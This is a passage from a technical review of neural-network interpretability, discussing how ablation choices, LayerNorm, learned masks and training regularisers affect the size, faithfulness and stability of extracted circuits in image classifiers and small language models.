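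Image-swap ablation replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another image, so each replacement is a value the unit really takes, but the result depends on which image is used. Żukowska and colleagues' swaps erase only the object, so whatever the network computes from the background stays the same, and the circuit can omit it without changing the output. This suited their aim of finding the parts that process the object. But if a model recognises boats partly by the water around them, the circuit leaves out part of what the decision depends on. Swapping in an image of another class makes the circuit larger, because the parts outside it now supply evidence for the wrong answer. With swaps of this kind, Zhang's circuits for the unpruned model held 19.8% of the nodes, compared with about 15% under mean ablation.

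It isn't clear whether zeros or averages generally give smaller circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a LessWrong post about small language models, reports that zeros usually gave smaller circuits. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name needed around 10 nodes with zeros and around 100 with averages. A researcher commenting on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori used zeros for the rest of the project, but later thought that the larger circuits from averages might have been more faithful.

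### How LayerNorm compensates for deleted nodes

In transformers, LayerNorm causes another problem. It subtracts the average of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. When ablation makes the entries smaller, their standard deviation falls, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the evidence for "zebra" in a token with s = 10. The total is 5, and dividing by s leaves 0.5 for later layers. A circuit with only five of these nodes adds 0.5. If deleting everything else has reduced s to 1, later layers still receive 0.5, so the five nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50.

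Drori checked whether this happens and found that the vectors entering the final LayerNorm were smaller in the pruned models. When Drori made the circuits use the original model's values of s, they had to be much larger to perform as well. Zhang ran a similar test on image classifiers, using circuits trained to match the labels with no limit on amplification. Fixing s at its original value lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points in the unpruned model and 11.3 points in a 90%-pruned copy. Amplification therefore helps some models' circuits much more than others', which makes comparisons of circuit size unreliable.

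To correct this, Zhang clamps the divisor so that each LayerNorm divides by max(s_clean, s), where s_clean is the full model's value of s on the same image. In the zebra example, the circuit's 0.5 is divided by 10, so later layers receive only 0.05. Using s_clean alone didn't work because mean ablation can also make s much larger than normal. When that happened, values overflowed during training, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes.

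The clamp affects the comparison between models. With it, the circuits of a 70%-pruned copy were 0.77 points larger than the original's, but without it they were 0.18 points smaller, which is within the margin of error. The clamp also means the circuit can't run alone, because it needs a number from the full model for every token. None of this applies to conv3:56, because Hamblin and colleagues' version of AlexNet has no normalisation layers.

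### Circuits that use the wrong rule

Many newer methods learn a mask, a set of on-off switches, one for each node, instead of ranking connections one at a time. An optimiser adjusts the switches to make the circuit perform well, with a penalty for every node it keeps. Because the optimiser tests nodes in combination, it can find smaller circuits than a ranking can. It can also find combinations that perform the task differently from the network.

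Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, then learned masks to extract circuits from them. Drori repeated the work on two-layer models. As Gao and colleagues had found, the circuits were usually smaller than in ordinary models, and they looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that these circuits weren't what the models actually used.

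One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with over 95% accuracy, only about 20 more nodes than the real pronoun task took. Drori also found nodes that played a different role in the circuit than in the full model. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

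The clearest case involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the gender of the first name. During extraction the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. Drori then tried sentences in which both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 extractions, 77 produced a circuit that performed well enough to test. Many of these circuits failed completely on the new sentences because they relied only on the second name.

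Another comment under Drori's post offers an explanation. In a large network, one can choose deletions whose side effects combine to produce almost any desired output. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete, with the aim of making the circuit fail. A circuit that works only because of a convenient set of deletions will fail this test.

Zhang found a similar problem in images. Masks trained on labels could make the model assign images of one class to an unrelated class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images and 19% of the nodes. When the labels were random, accuracy stayed near chance, so the masks were connecting something the model detects to an answer it doesn't normally give, rather than memorising images. Zhang therefore trained the main circuits to match the model's own decisions. This training doesn't reward a circuit for improving on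 the model, but the circuit could still follow a different rule that agrees with the model on the images used, as both pronoun rules did on Drori's original sentences.

Hamblin and colleagues' circuits are less prone to this problem. They ranked kernels without searching for a combination that scored well, and each circuit had to reproduce a graded response over many images, which is harder to match spuriously than a yes-or-no answer. However, they used the same images for ranking and testing.

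### Why repeated extractions disagree

Even a circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each class, using a different sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), so two circuits of 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89 edges. This is far above the overlap of about 0.05 expected between two random selections of 10% of a network's edges, but the circuits still differ considerably.

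Żukowska and colleagues interpret the disagreement as real redundancy, meaning that the model has several partly separate ways to recognise a class. The extraction could instead be unstable, and they report some evidence for this. Overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement was sampling noise. They also note that small random differences early in an extraction can grow as it proceeds.

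In Zhang's reruns, two extractions that used the same images in the same order overlapped by only 0.65, though the circuits were about equally large. Even identical runs disagreed on about 3% of nodes, because calculations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable. Since these circuits contain only about 15% of the nodes, a 3% difference implies an overlap of roughly 0.8.

The size of an extracted circuit can also depend on the order in which the optimiser sees the images. When Zhang showed it all the images of a class before the others, the circuits of a 90%-pruned copy were 6.1 percentage points larger than the original model's. With the same images shuffled, the difference was 1.46 points. Most of the change came from the original model, whose circuits were smaller and less faithful with sorted images. The sorting was responsible, since a new random starting point and a second shuffled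 order each barely changed the result in a check on six classes.

Instability in the extracted circuit is compatible with redundancy in the network. Two different circuits that both work may be real alternatives, with noise determining only which one the method finds. They may also share a core that works by itself and differ only in edges that neither needs. Testing the shared edges alone could distinguish these cases, because they would work only in the second.

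Anani and colleagues came close to such a test with their consistently selected channels. These channels worked better than the ordinary circuits in ResNet-101 and about equally well in ViT-B/16. To the extent that class accuracy is a reliable measure, these results favour padding over redundancy.

Anani and colleagues also derived a guarantee. A channel enters the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the random image subsets, and stays out for certain if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out. If each subset omits each image with probability p, the guarantee covers up to r additions, removals or replacements of images, where

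r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

A changed image is missing from a share p of the subsets, so the results for those subsets can't change. With p = 0.6, replacing one image can affect at most 40% of the votes. A channel with 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority.

For these values r is 1, so the main guarantee for image classifiers covers a change to one image out of 50. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than it sounds, because a channel that falls from 95% to 55% still has a majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so a new extraction could leave it out. Guarantees for larger changes require omitting more images from each subset. With 1,000 images per class, Anani and colleagues reached r = 59 and still got better accuracy than with the ordinary method. In practice the circuits were very stable, with an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 runs with different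 random subsets.

An extraction method can be stable but consistently wrong. For example, ranking kernels by the size of their weights doesn't use images, so changing the image set can't alter the result. This method would have an unlimited stability guarantee, even though it preserves features less well than gradient-based scores do.

### What a claim of sparsity must state

The fraction of a model that a circuit keeps is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. Zhang's circuits for the unpruned model contain 15.0% of its nodes, 22.8% of its weights (counting the weights that feed those nodes), and 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units.

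The 15.0% figure also depends on the ablation and the required faithfulness. It applies to mean ablation with the LayerNorm clamp and an average κ of 0.69, and it is only an upper bound. On 20 of the classes, Zhang tried three size penalties and kept the smallest circuit that reached the required κ, which lowered the average to 9.2%.

The choice of images matters because a circuit only has to work on the images used to test it. Anani and colleagues used 50 images of the class, while Zhang added 50 of other classes, so that a circuit also had to reject those. The claim for conv3:56 is only that, when all but 13 of its roughly 12,700 eligible kernels are set to zero, the filter's responses still correlate highly with its original ones across 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class.

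## How sparsity varies across features and layers

To see how sparsity varies across filters, Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. They did this in the ordinary network and in a regularised one, which they had trained further with a penalty that favours small weights.

In the regularised network, nearly every filter could lose half of its eligible kernels and still keep a correlation above 0.99 with its original responses, which means the remaining circuit accounts for about 98% of their variance. The filters began to differ when around 20% of the kernels were left, and the differences grew as the circuits shrank. Some filters deteriorated quickly, while a few still responded almost normally with 0.1% of their kernels.

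The 0.99 figure applies only to the regularised network. Hamblin and colleagues plot the distribution for the ordinary network and describe the same general pattern, in which only some features tolerate extreme pruning, but they give no comparable threshold.

The penalty had already pushed many kernels close to zero, which also makes surviving a 50% cut less impressive. Hamblin and colleagues list the share of kernels in each layer whose average weight was still above 0.001. Together with AlexNet's layer sizes, these shares imply that about 18% of the kernels eligible for a third-layer filter were already near zero, compared with 42% for a fourth-layer filter and 39% for a fifth-layer one. A method that halves a fifth-layer filter's graph can therefore take nearly four-fifths of its deletions from kernels that do almost nothing. The differences below 20% are more informative, because circuits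 of that size have to leave out many kernels with substantial weights.

### Circuits that come apart

Many of the smallest circuits had no complete path from the pixels to the feature, so they scored zero. Across all 896 filters of the regularised network, the disconnection rates give about 51 such circuits when 1% of the kernels are kept, 267 at 0.5% and 723 at 0.1%, which leaves only about 170 filters that could have a nonzero score at 0.1%.

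The low scores at that size reflect how many kernels a filter needs and whether its highest-scoring kernels happen to connect. The circuits have more than enough kernels for a path. A path to a third-layer filter takes three kernels and the circuit has 13, while a path to a fifth-layer filter takes five and the circuit has 185.

Many connected circuits also contain dead ends. Consider the earlier toy network, in which 140 kernels feed into a third-layer filter, and suppose a circuit keeps six of them:

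| Kernel | Does it lie on a path from pixels to feature? |
|---|---|
| Red → A | Yes |
| Green → A | Yes |
| Blue → B | No, B leads nowhere |
| A → D | Yes |
| C → D | No, C receives no input |
| D → feature | Yes |

The circuit nominally keeps six kernels, or 4.3% of the total, but only four of them (2.9%) can carry information about the image. Hamblin and colleagues call the 2.9% figure the "effective sparsity". For a connected circuit, it is a better measure of how few kernels the feature depends on. For a disconnected circuit, it is zero because none of the kernels is on a complete path from the image to the feature.

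### How the score favours small layers

ActGrad ranks all of a filter's eligible kernels together across layers. Kernels in one layer can score higher than those in another without mattering more to the feature, so the share of a circuit's kernels in each layer is partly an artifact of the scoring method.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) explains where such a bias can come from. In a ReLU network without bias terms, increasing all the weights in any one layer by 1% also increases the feature by 1%. The sum of w · ∂f/∂w over a layer measures this effect, so it equals the feature's value for every layer. In the earlier example with fur and wheels, the scores in each of the two layers add up to 2.05, the response of the snout feature.

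If every layer has the same total score, kernels in large layers have lower scores on average than kernels in small ones. A method that ranks all kernels together will then prune the largest layers most heavily. Tanaka and colleagues used this to explain layer-collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed.

For a fifth-layer AlexNet filter, the rule gives the following averages. The layer sizes and map sizes come from PyTorch's code, and the last column is a calculation, not a measurement:

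| Layer | Eligible kernels | Positions in each kernel's map | Average ActGrad score, with the fourth layer set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 192 | 3,025 | 29 |
| Second | 12,288 | 729 | 1.9 |
| Third | 73,728 | 169 | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 98,304 | 169 | 1 |
| Fifth | 256 | 169 | 384 |

ActGrad averages over positions instead of summing over them, which lowers the scores of first-layer kernels most because their maps are the largest. With summing, a typical first-layer kernel would score 512 times as high as a typical fourth-layer one, instead of 29 times.

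The calculation predicts that a 10% circuit will keep nearly all of the first layer, and it suggests why small circuits become disconnected. A 0.1% circuit for this filter contains 185 kernels. If every kernel had exactly the average score for its layer, all 185 would come from the filter's own 256, and nothing would connect them to the image. Real scores vary a great deal within a layer, so the circuit includes some kernels from the middle layers even though their average score is lower.

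The equal-totals rule is only approximate here because ActGrad and SNIP take absolute values, which prevents the cancellation between positive and negative terms that the exact rule needs, and because AlexNet's biases account for part of the total. Tanaka and colleagues found that SNIP scores followed the rule closely in VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG11, but they tested it before training and scored weights by their effect on the loss rather than on a single feature.

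Scoring in rounds should help, because after each cut the same total score is divided among fewer kernels in the layer, so their average rises and the next cut is less likely to empty the layer. Tanaka and colleagues proved that repeated scoring prevents layer-collapse completely if the scores are all positive and follow the rule exactly. FORCE doesn't meet those conditions, but it does rescore after each round, which may be why it was slightly ahead of ActGrad among the smallest circuits.

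The bias also affects comparisons between features. If two circuits each keep almost all of the first layer, they will overlap almost completely there, even if the features have nothing in common.

### Comparing filters at different depths

A fifth-layer filter has nearly 15 times as many eligible kernels as a third-layer filter, so a circuit that keeps 10% of them has about 18,500 kernels for the fifth-layer filter and 1,270 for the third-layer filter. If the fifth-layer filter also needed only 1,270 kernels, its circuit would keep 0.7% of the eligible kernels. It would look almost 15 times as sparse as the third-layer circuit, though a diagram of it would be just as hard to read.

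Most of this difference comes from the third and fourth layers, which hold 93% of the kernels eligible for a fifth-layer filter. If a 10% circuit keeps all 192 first-layer kernels, they make up about 1% of the circuit for a fifth-layer filter and 15% for a third-layer one. A bias towards the first layer would therefore add very little to the kept fraction for a deep filter, but quite a lot for a shallow one.

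Pooling all 896 filters into one distribution mixes these differences between layers with differences between features. Comparing filters within one layer avoids this, since they all have the same number of eligible kernels. Comparisons between layers need both the kept fraction, which shows how much of the available network a feature can do without, and the number of kernels, which shows how complicated its circuit is.

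### Depth trends in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how much each channel contributes to the network's final decision. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and several layers of ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network. Their method, integrated gradients, moves from a baseline input to the real photograph in ten steps and adds up each channel's effect on the score of the predicted class. Because it uses more than one point between the two, it is less likely than ActGrad to give a channel a score of zero just because a ReLU is off for the full image.

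To measure how concentrated the contributions are, Melander and colleagues used the Hoyer index. For n channels with contributions c, the usual formula is

H = (√n − Σ|c_i| / √(Σ c_i²)) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes, so a higher value means greater sparsity, the opposite of the kept fraction. For example, contributions of 2, 2, 0.2 and 0.2 give an index of 0.45. In a layer with many channels, the index is about 0.5 if a quarter of them contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing.

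In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations at every depth and became sparser towards the output. An active channel may have little effect on the decision, so it makes sense that fewer channels contribute than are active. Melander and colleagues also averaged the contributions for each class and found that describing the differences between classes took more independent dimensions in later layers. In these layers, the decision about one photograph depends on fewer channels, but different classes use different combinations of channels.

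The trend was less simple in the vision transformer ViT-B, where Melander and colleagues measured the token vectors after each block, the hidden units of the MLPs and the outputs of the attention heads. They describe sparsity falling at first and rising later, which is a U, although they call it an "inverted U". The MLP units came close to maximum sparsity near the end of the network, then became less sparse in the final layer.

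The sparsity of the MLP and attention layers is hard to interpret, because removing either layer from a single block lowers performance by only about 10%. The residual stream still carries the results of earlier blocks to later blocks. A few hidden units may therefore account for most of an MLP's contribution to the decision when that contribution is small.

The sparsity also did not follow the division into attention heads. Melander and colleagues added up the contributions within each of the 12 heads in a layer and compared these sums with those for 12 random groups of the same channels. The real heads were slightly sparser, but the difference was well within the variation between images. The channels that mattered were spread across the heads, so a circuit made of whole heads would probably include many unnecessary channels.

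These results don't establish that deeper features have sparser circuits. Melander and colleagues measured how the decision depends on a layer, whereas a feature's circuit is the set of connections leading into it. A late channel could be one of the few that matter for recognising a violin and still depend on tens of thousands of earlier kernels. The Hoyer index also measures sparsity on one image at a time, while a circuit has to work on all images.

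### Why some features need more kernels

Filters that respond to simple patterns may need fewer kernels, but Hamblin and colleagues did not rate the complexity of the 896 filters' patterns. Depth would also complicate comparing simple and complex patterns, since later filters tend to respond to more complex patterns and have more eligible kernels.

A filter may also need more kernels if it responds to several unrelated things. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that the circuit for such a filter may be the union of separate circuits, one for each kind of image. Two circuits of 1,000 kernels with an overlap of 0.2 would have a union of about 1,670. This would make polysemantic features less sparse than others, but Hamblin and colleagues did not compare the two groups. In the regularised network, one fifth-layer filter that responds to terriers' faces and metal cylinders kept a correlation above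 0.999 after half of its kernels were removed. A filter with two meanings can therefore survive moderate pruning, but nearly all the filters survived that much.

Inhibition is the explanation with the most developed theory. In an abstract on *Diverse visual feature selectivity*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) point out that about half the weights in a typical network are negative, and argue that accounts of features as combinations of parts leave out what these weights do. A banana detector has to respond to yellow curves, but it must not respond when the curve is a duck's bill. One or two excitatory kernels might be enough to detect bananas, while each banana lookalike could require its own inhibitory kernel.

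In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) added up the positive and negative effects on a feature separately to look for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit it at once. They found such images for a curve detector in InceptionV1. In some, a curve in one place excited the detector while another part of the image inhibited it. In others, different channels excited and inhibited it at the same place. The negative weights keep the detector from responding to these images as if they contained the right kind of curve.

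Some inhibition may exist only because a network stores more features than it has channels, an arrangement called superposition. Features that share channels interfere with one another, and negative weights can cancel the interference. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each output received signals only from its own input. With fewer units, the outputs also received excitation and inhibition from unrelated inputs, which largely cancelled out. But networks that computed XOR needed inhibition even when they had enough units, so superposition doesn't explain all inhibition.

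One test for signs of superposition in InceptionV1 used 20 random units from each layer. The images that activated these units most were nearly all different at every depth. But in deeper layers, the images with the largest combined excitation and inhibition were often the same for many units. This would be expected if some images contain features that interfere with many others, and it suggests that deeper features rely more on cancellation.

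Cancellation may make a circuit larger, but this is still a conjecture, since neither of these 2024 works measures circuit size. If interference and the inhibition that cancels it have no other role, a circuit could drop both without changing the feature. ActGrad would tend to keep both, because each has a large effect when the other is present. A filter could then look dense because of how ActGrad scores kernels, even though a much smaller circuit would reproduce it.

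The correlation test can also miss the loss of useful inhibition. Suppose a filter's responses have a standard deviation of 1 across the 2,000 test photographs, and deleting an inhibitory kernel raises its response by 3 on the two photographs of ducks. The correlation is still about 0.995. A circuit can therefore lose the inhibition that excludes one class and still pass the 0.99 threshold, but the correlation would fall noticeably for a filter that has to exclude hundreds of classes. Comparing inhibition strength with the fraction of kernels kept, across filters in the same layer, would show whether filters that exclude many classes need the most kernels.

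## Whether ordinary training is enough to produce the sparsity

Some of the clearest figures for sparse features come from the AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues trained to favour small weights. Those figures can't show what training does when sparsity isn't a goal.

### Which training counts as natural

Sparsity is natural if nobody designed the training objective or procedure to produce it. Image classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Most training procedures add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and some add dropout, which sets the outputs of random units to zero during training. Engineers use both to keep the network from memorising its training images.

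| Training | Is the resulting sparsity natural? |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | Yes |
| Cross-entropy with weight decay or dropout | Yes, but weight decay is disputable |
| An added penalty on absolute weights (L1) or on groups of weights | No |
| Pruning during training, or weights held at zero from the start | No |

It is odd to define ordinary training by intention, but excluding weight decay would rule out nearly every public image classifier. Dropout is less of a concern in AlexNet, which applies it only after the convolutional layers.

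Weight decay amounts to a penalty on squared weights. In a linear model, such a penalty makes weights small but not zero, because its pull fades as a weight shrinks. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain why ReLU networks are different. A ReLU unit with input weights w, output weights v and threshold b computes v · ReLU(w · x − b). Doubling w and b while halving v leaves the result unchanged, so weight decay favours whichever split is cheapest. That is the one where w and v have equal length, and the penalty then becomes

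½(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²) = ‖w‖ ‖v‖

If one rescales the unit so that w has length 1, the penalty is ‖v‖, with no square. Its pull stays constant as v shrinks, so it can push a unit of little use all the way to zero. Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso and use it to get sparse solutions. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which each input passes through two weights in a row. Weight decay on both weights is then equivalent to an L1 penalty on their product. On this view, training a network with weight decay already imposes a sparsity penalty.

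However, the equivalence describes the best solution to the training problem, and training may not reach it. According to *PathProx* (2022), gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces such sparse solutions, though *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which very long training did. The penalty also acts on whole units. It favours networks with fewer units, but does not favour units that ignore most of their inputs, as sparse features do. I would therefore still count sparsity in networks trained with weight decay as natural, and check for dead units separately.

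### The regularised AlexNet

Hamblin and colleagues' regularised AlexNet is clearly on the other side. They took a trained AlexNet and finetuned it for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) with an explicit sparsity penalty. If S is the sum of the absolute weights in one kernel, the penalty for a layer is

0.002 × (0.6 R_½ + 0.4 R_1), where R_½ = Σ_in (Σ_out √S_out,in)² and R_1 = Σ S_out,in

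R_1 is an ordinary L1 penalty. R_½ also encourages the network to concentrate its weight in few kernels. For example, two kernels that leave the same channel, each with S = 1, contribute (1 + 1)² = 4 to R_½, while a single kernel with S = 2 contributes 2. R_1 is 2 in both cases.

The finetuning lowered top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is correct, from 56.55% to 53.03%. Hamblin and colleagues counted a kernel as remaining if its average absolute weight was above 0.001:

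| Layer | Kernels | Share remaining | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 192 | 100% | 192 |
| Second | 12,288 | 82.0% | about 10,080 |
| Third | 73,728 | 53.8% | about 39,670 |
| Fourth | 98,304 | 63.4% | about 62,330 |
| Fifth | 65,536 | 58.1% | about 38,080 |

In all, about 60% of the kernels remained. Many of the detailed results depend on this network, including the correlations above 0.99 with half the kernels removed, the counts of disconnected circuits and dead ends, and the filter that responds to terriers and metal cylinders.

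The central finding doesn't depend on regularisation. The comparison of pruning methods covered four ordinary networks and the regularised one, and small circuits preserved many features in all five. The wide variation among AlexNet's 896 filters also appeared in both the ordinary and regularised versions. Hamblin and colleagues describe conv3:56 only as an AlexNet filter, so there is some doubt about which version its 13-kernel circuit came from.

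### Filters that die without a sparsity penalty

Even without such a penalty, training can switch off whole filters. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this in networks with batch normalisation, a step that gives each filter's output an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of images. The network then multiplies the normalised value x̂ by a learned scale γ, adds a learned offset β and applies a ReLU:

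y = ReLU(γx̂ + β)

If γ is 1 and β is −2, the filter is active only where x̂ exceeds 2, which is about 2% of positions if x̂ has a normal distribution. The classification loss can change the filter only through those positions, because the ReLU's gradient is zero everywhere else. Weight decay shrinks the filter at every step, whether or not it is active. If the filter is active too rarely, updates from the loss don't offset the shrinkage, and the filter stops responding to any image.

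How often this happens depends heavily on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of images. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients still move. Mehta and colleagues trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They counted filters as dead if their scale was below 0.001, and confirmed that removing them did not change the test error.

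| Optimiser and regulariser | Dead filters, CIFAR-10 | Dead filters, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 at its most accurate setting | 0% | 0% |
| Adam, no regulariser | 0% | 0% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 3% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 70% | 47% |

L2 regularisation adds the shrinkage to the gradient, whereas weight decay applies it separately. The difference matters with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so magnifies the L2 term when the loss gives a filter almost no gradient. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) supports this with a calculation for rarely active units. The number of steps needed to shrink a weight to size δ grows with log log(1/δ) under Adam, but with log(1/δ) under SGD with momentum. Mehta and colleagues found that SGD also produced dead filters when they strengthened the regularisation,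 but only at settings that reduced accuracy.

Fewer filters died on harder tasks. On ImageNet, the seven-layer network lost at most 0.2% of its filters, and VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG11, lost 292 of 4,224, or about 7%. Fewer also died in narrower networks. On CIFAR-100, halving the width of all but the first layer cut the share of dead filters from 46% to 10%. Filters therefore seem to die mainly when a network has more of them than its task requires.

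Mehta and colleagues propose that selective filters, those active on few images, die first. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?*, tested whether training kills the least useful filters. They used SGD and repeatedly reset the learning rate to its starting value. Filters began to die only in the second round of training, and they still died when the labels were random. They also died after Zhou and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which destroys whatever the filters had learned. Removing the dead filters gave no better accuracy than thinning all the layers uniformly to save the same amount of computation.

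These tests are evidence against the idea that training prunes unimportant filters. They are weaker evidence against the claim about selective filters, since a shuffled filter can also be rarely active. Zhou and colleagues attribute the filter deaths mainly to noisy gradients, which can push γ and β to values where the ReLU is almost always off. Either way, the deaths are weak evidence about what the network has learned from its images.

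Dead filters can still make features look sparse. If 70% of the filters in each of two neighbouring layers are dead, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the kernels between those layers join two live filters. A later feature could use every one of those kernels and still have a kept fraction of 9% between those layers. This particular mechanism can't explain the results for AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation. ResNet18 does have it, so for that network it would be better to exclude dead filters before counting the eligible kernels.

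### Why image tasks might favour sparse networks

There is also a theoretical argument that the task itself should lead to sparse networks. The physicist and neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio has developed it with various colleagues under the name compositional sparsity. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a recent version, which one can set out in four steps:

1. The function that a classifier has to learn is one that a computer can calculate efficiently, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.
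2. Every such function is compositionally sparse. One can build it from a polynomial number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs.
3. A deep network wired in the same way can approximate the function with relatively few parameters.
4. Training finds a network of this kind.

The first step is a mild assumption. Danhofer and colleagues prove the second by translating the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs. The third rests on an earlier theorem about approximation. To reach an error of ε on a function of d variables, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network that follows the function's structure needs about d · ε^(−2). For ten variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network may need ten billion parameters and the deep one about a thousand.

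But the second step is too general to predict sparse features. A filter that sums signals from 192 channels looks dense, yet the sum is equivalent to 191 additions of two numbers each. So even a network that uses all its kernels computes a compositionally sparse function, though the sparse version may need many more layers than AlexNet has. Convolution builds in some sparsity, as Danhofer and colleagues point out, because each filter takes input from only a small patch. But it doesn't limit which channels a filter uses, and Hamblin and colleagues measured sparsity across channels.

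The argument is incomplete at its fourth step. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question whether SGD can discover a function's sparse structure without help from the architecture or an explicit penalty. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some functions with small circuits cannot be learned efficiently from examples by any algorithm. Others are learnable, such as staircase functions, whose complicated terms build on simpler ones that the network can learn first.

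Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, remove the older theory's requirement that a network have fewer parameters than training examples. They limit the size of the weights instead, so the network can be as wide as one likes. The number of examples needed still depends mainly on how many inputs each simpler function has. But their theorem concerns the network that fits the data best within the limit, not the one that gradient descent reaches. It also guarantees only low error and doesn't show that the weights are sparse.

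Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, come closer to closing the gap. They gave networks tasks in which only some of the inputs mattered, and looked at the first-layer weights on the others. SGD with small batches shrank those weights towards zero. Gradient descent on the full dataset fitted the task about equally well but left many of them in place. For networks without ReLUs, they proved that one step multiplies an irrelevant weight, on average, by

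1 − η·a·m (full dataset) or 1 − η·a·m − η²a²c²/(2b) (batches of b examples)

Here η is the learning rate, m is the input's average squared value, a measures how strongly later layers use the hidden unit, and c depends on how the input is distributed. The extra term comes from differences between batches, so smaller batches give more shrinkage. If later layers stop using the unit, a becomes zero and the first-layer weight stays at the value it had reached.

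This is evidence that ordinary training can remove connections to inputs that are irrelevant to the whole task. But the wheel channel in the earlier snout example is useful for other classes, so the result doesn't imply that training will remove the snout detector's connection to it.

*Sifting out the features by pruning* (Pellegrini and Biroli, 2021) shows more directly that image tasks can shape which connections survive pruning. Pellegrini and Biroli trained a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit was connected to every pixel, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They then removed the smallest 30% of the weights in each hidden layer, reset the rest to their values from early in training, trained again, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12% by the time 99% of the weights were gone. The most connected first-layer units were now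 connected to small groups of neighbouring pixels, and many resembled the edge detectors of a convolutional network, although the architecture contained no information about which pixels were neighbours.

The local structure depended on having enough data and meaningful labels. It disappeared when Pellegrini and Biroli used only a small part of the dataset. It persisted when they merged the 1,000 classes into ten meaningful groups, such as dogs and devices, but not when they merged them into ten arbitrary ones. Filter death, by contrast, continues with random labels. Because they pruned during training, the final network's sparsity isn't natural. But the result does suggest that ordinary training makes the useful local weights larger than the rest, since otherwise pruning by size would not have kept them.

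### The missing control

None of this shows whether training makes features sparse or whether they are sparse from the start. One way to test this is to repeat Hamblin and colleagues' extraction on an AlexNet with random weights, using the same photographs and circuit sizes. If pruning affected random filters no more than trained ones, training could not be the cause. Hamblin and colleagues compared their circuits with randomly chosen ones, but in trained networks, so that comparison tests the ranking of the kernels, not the effect of training.

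An untrained filter should tolerate some pruning. If it sums many independent inputs of equal variance, using normally distributed weights, then keeping the largest half of the weights by magnitude preserves 93% of the variance, a correlation of 0.96 with the full response. Keeping the largest tenth gives a correlation of 0.66. In a deep network, these losses build up from layer to layer. But the channels of an untrained network might all rise and fall with the photograph's contrast, in which case a few of them could replace the rest. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

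A second version of the control would shuffle the kernels within each layer of a trained network, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled filters were as sparse as the originals, the sparsity would come from training making a few weights much larger than the others, not from training connecting particular features.

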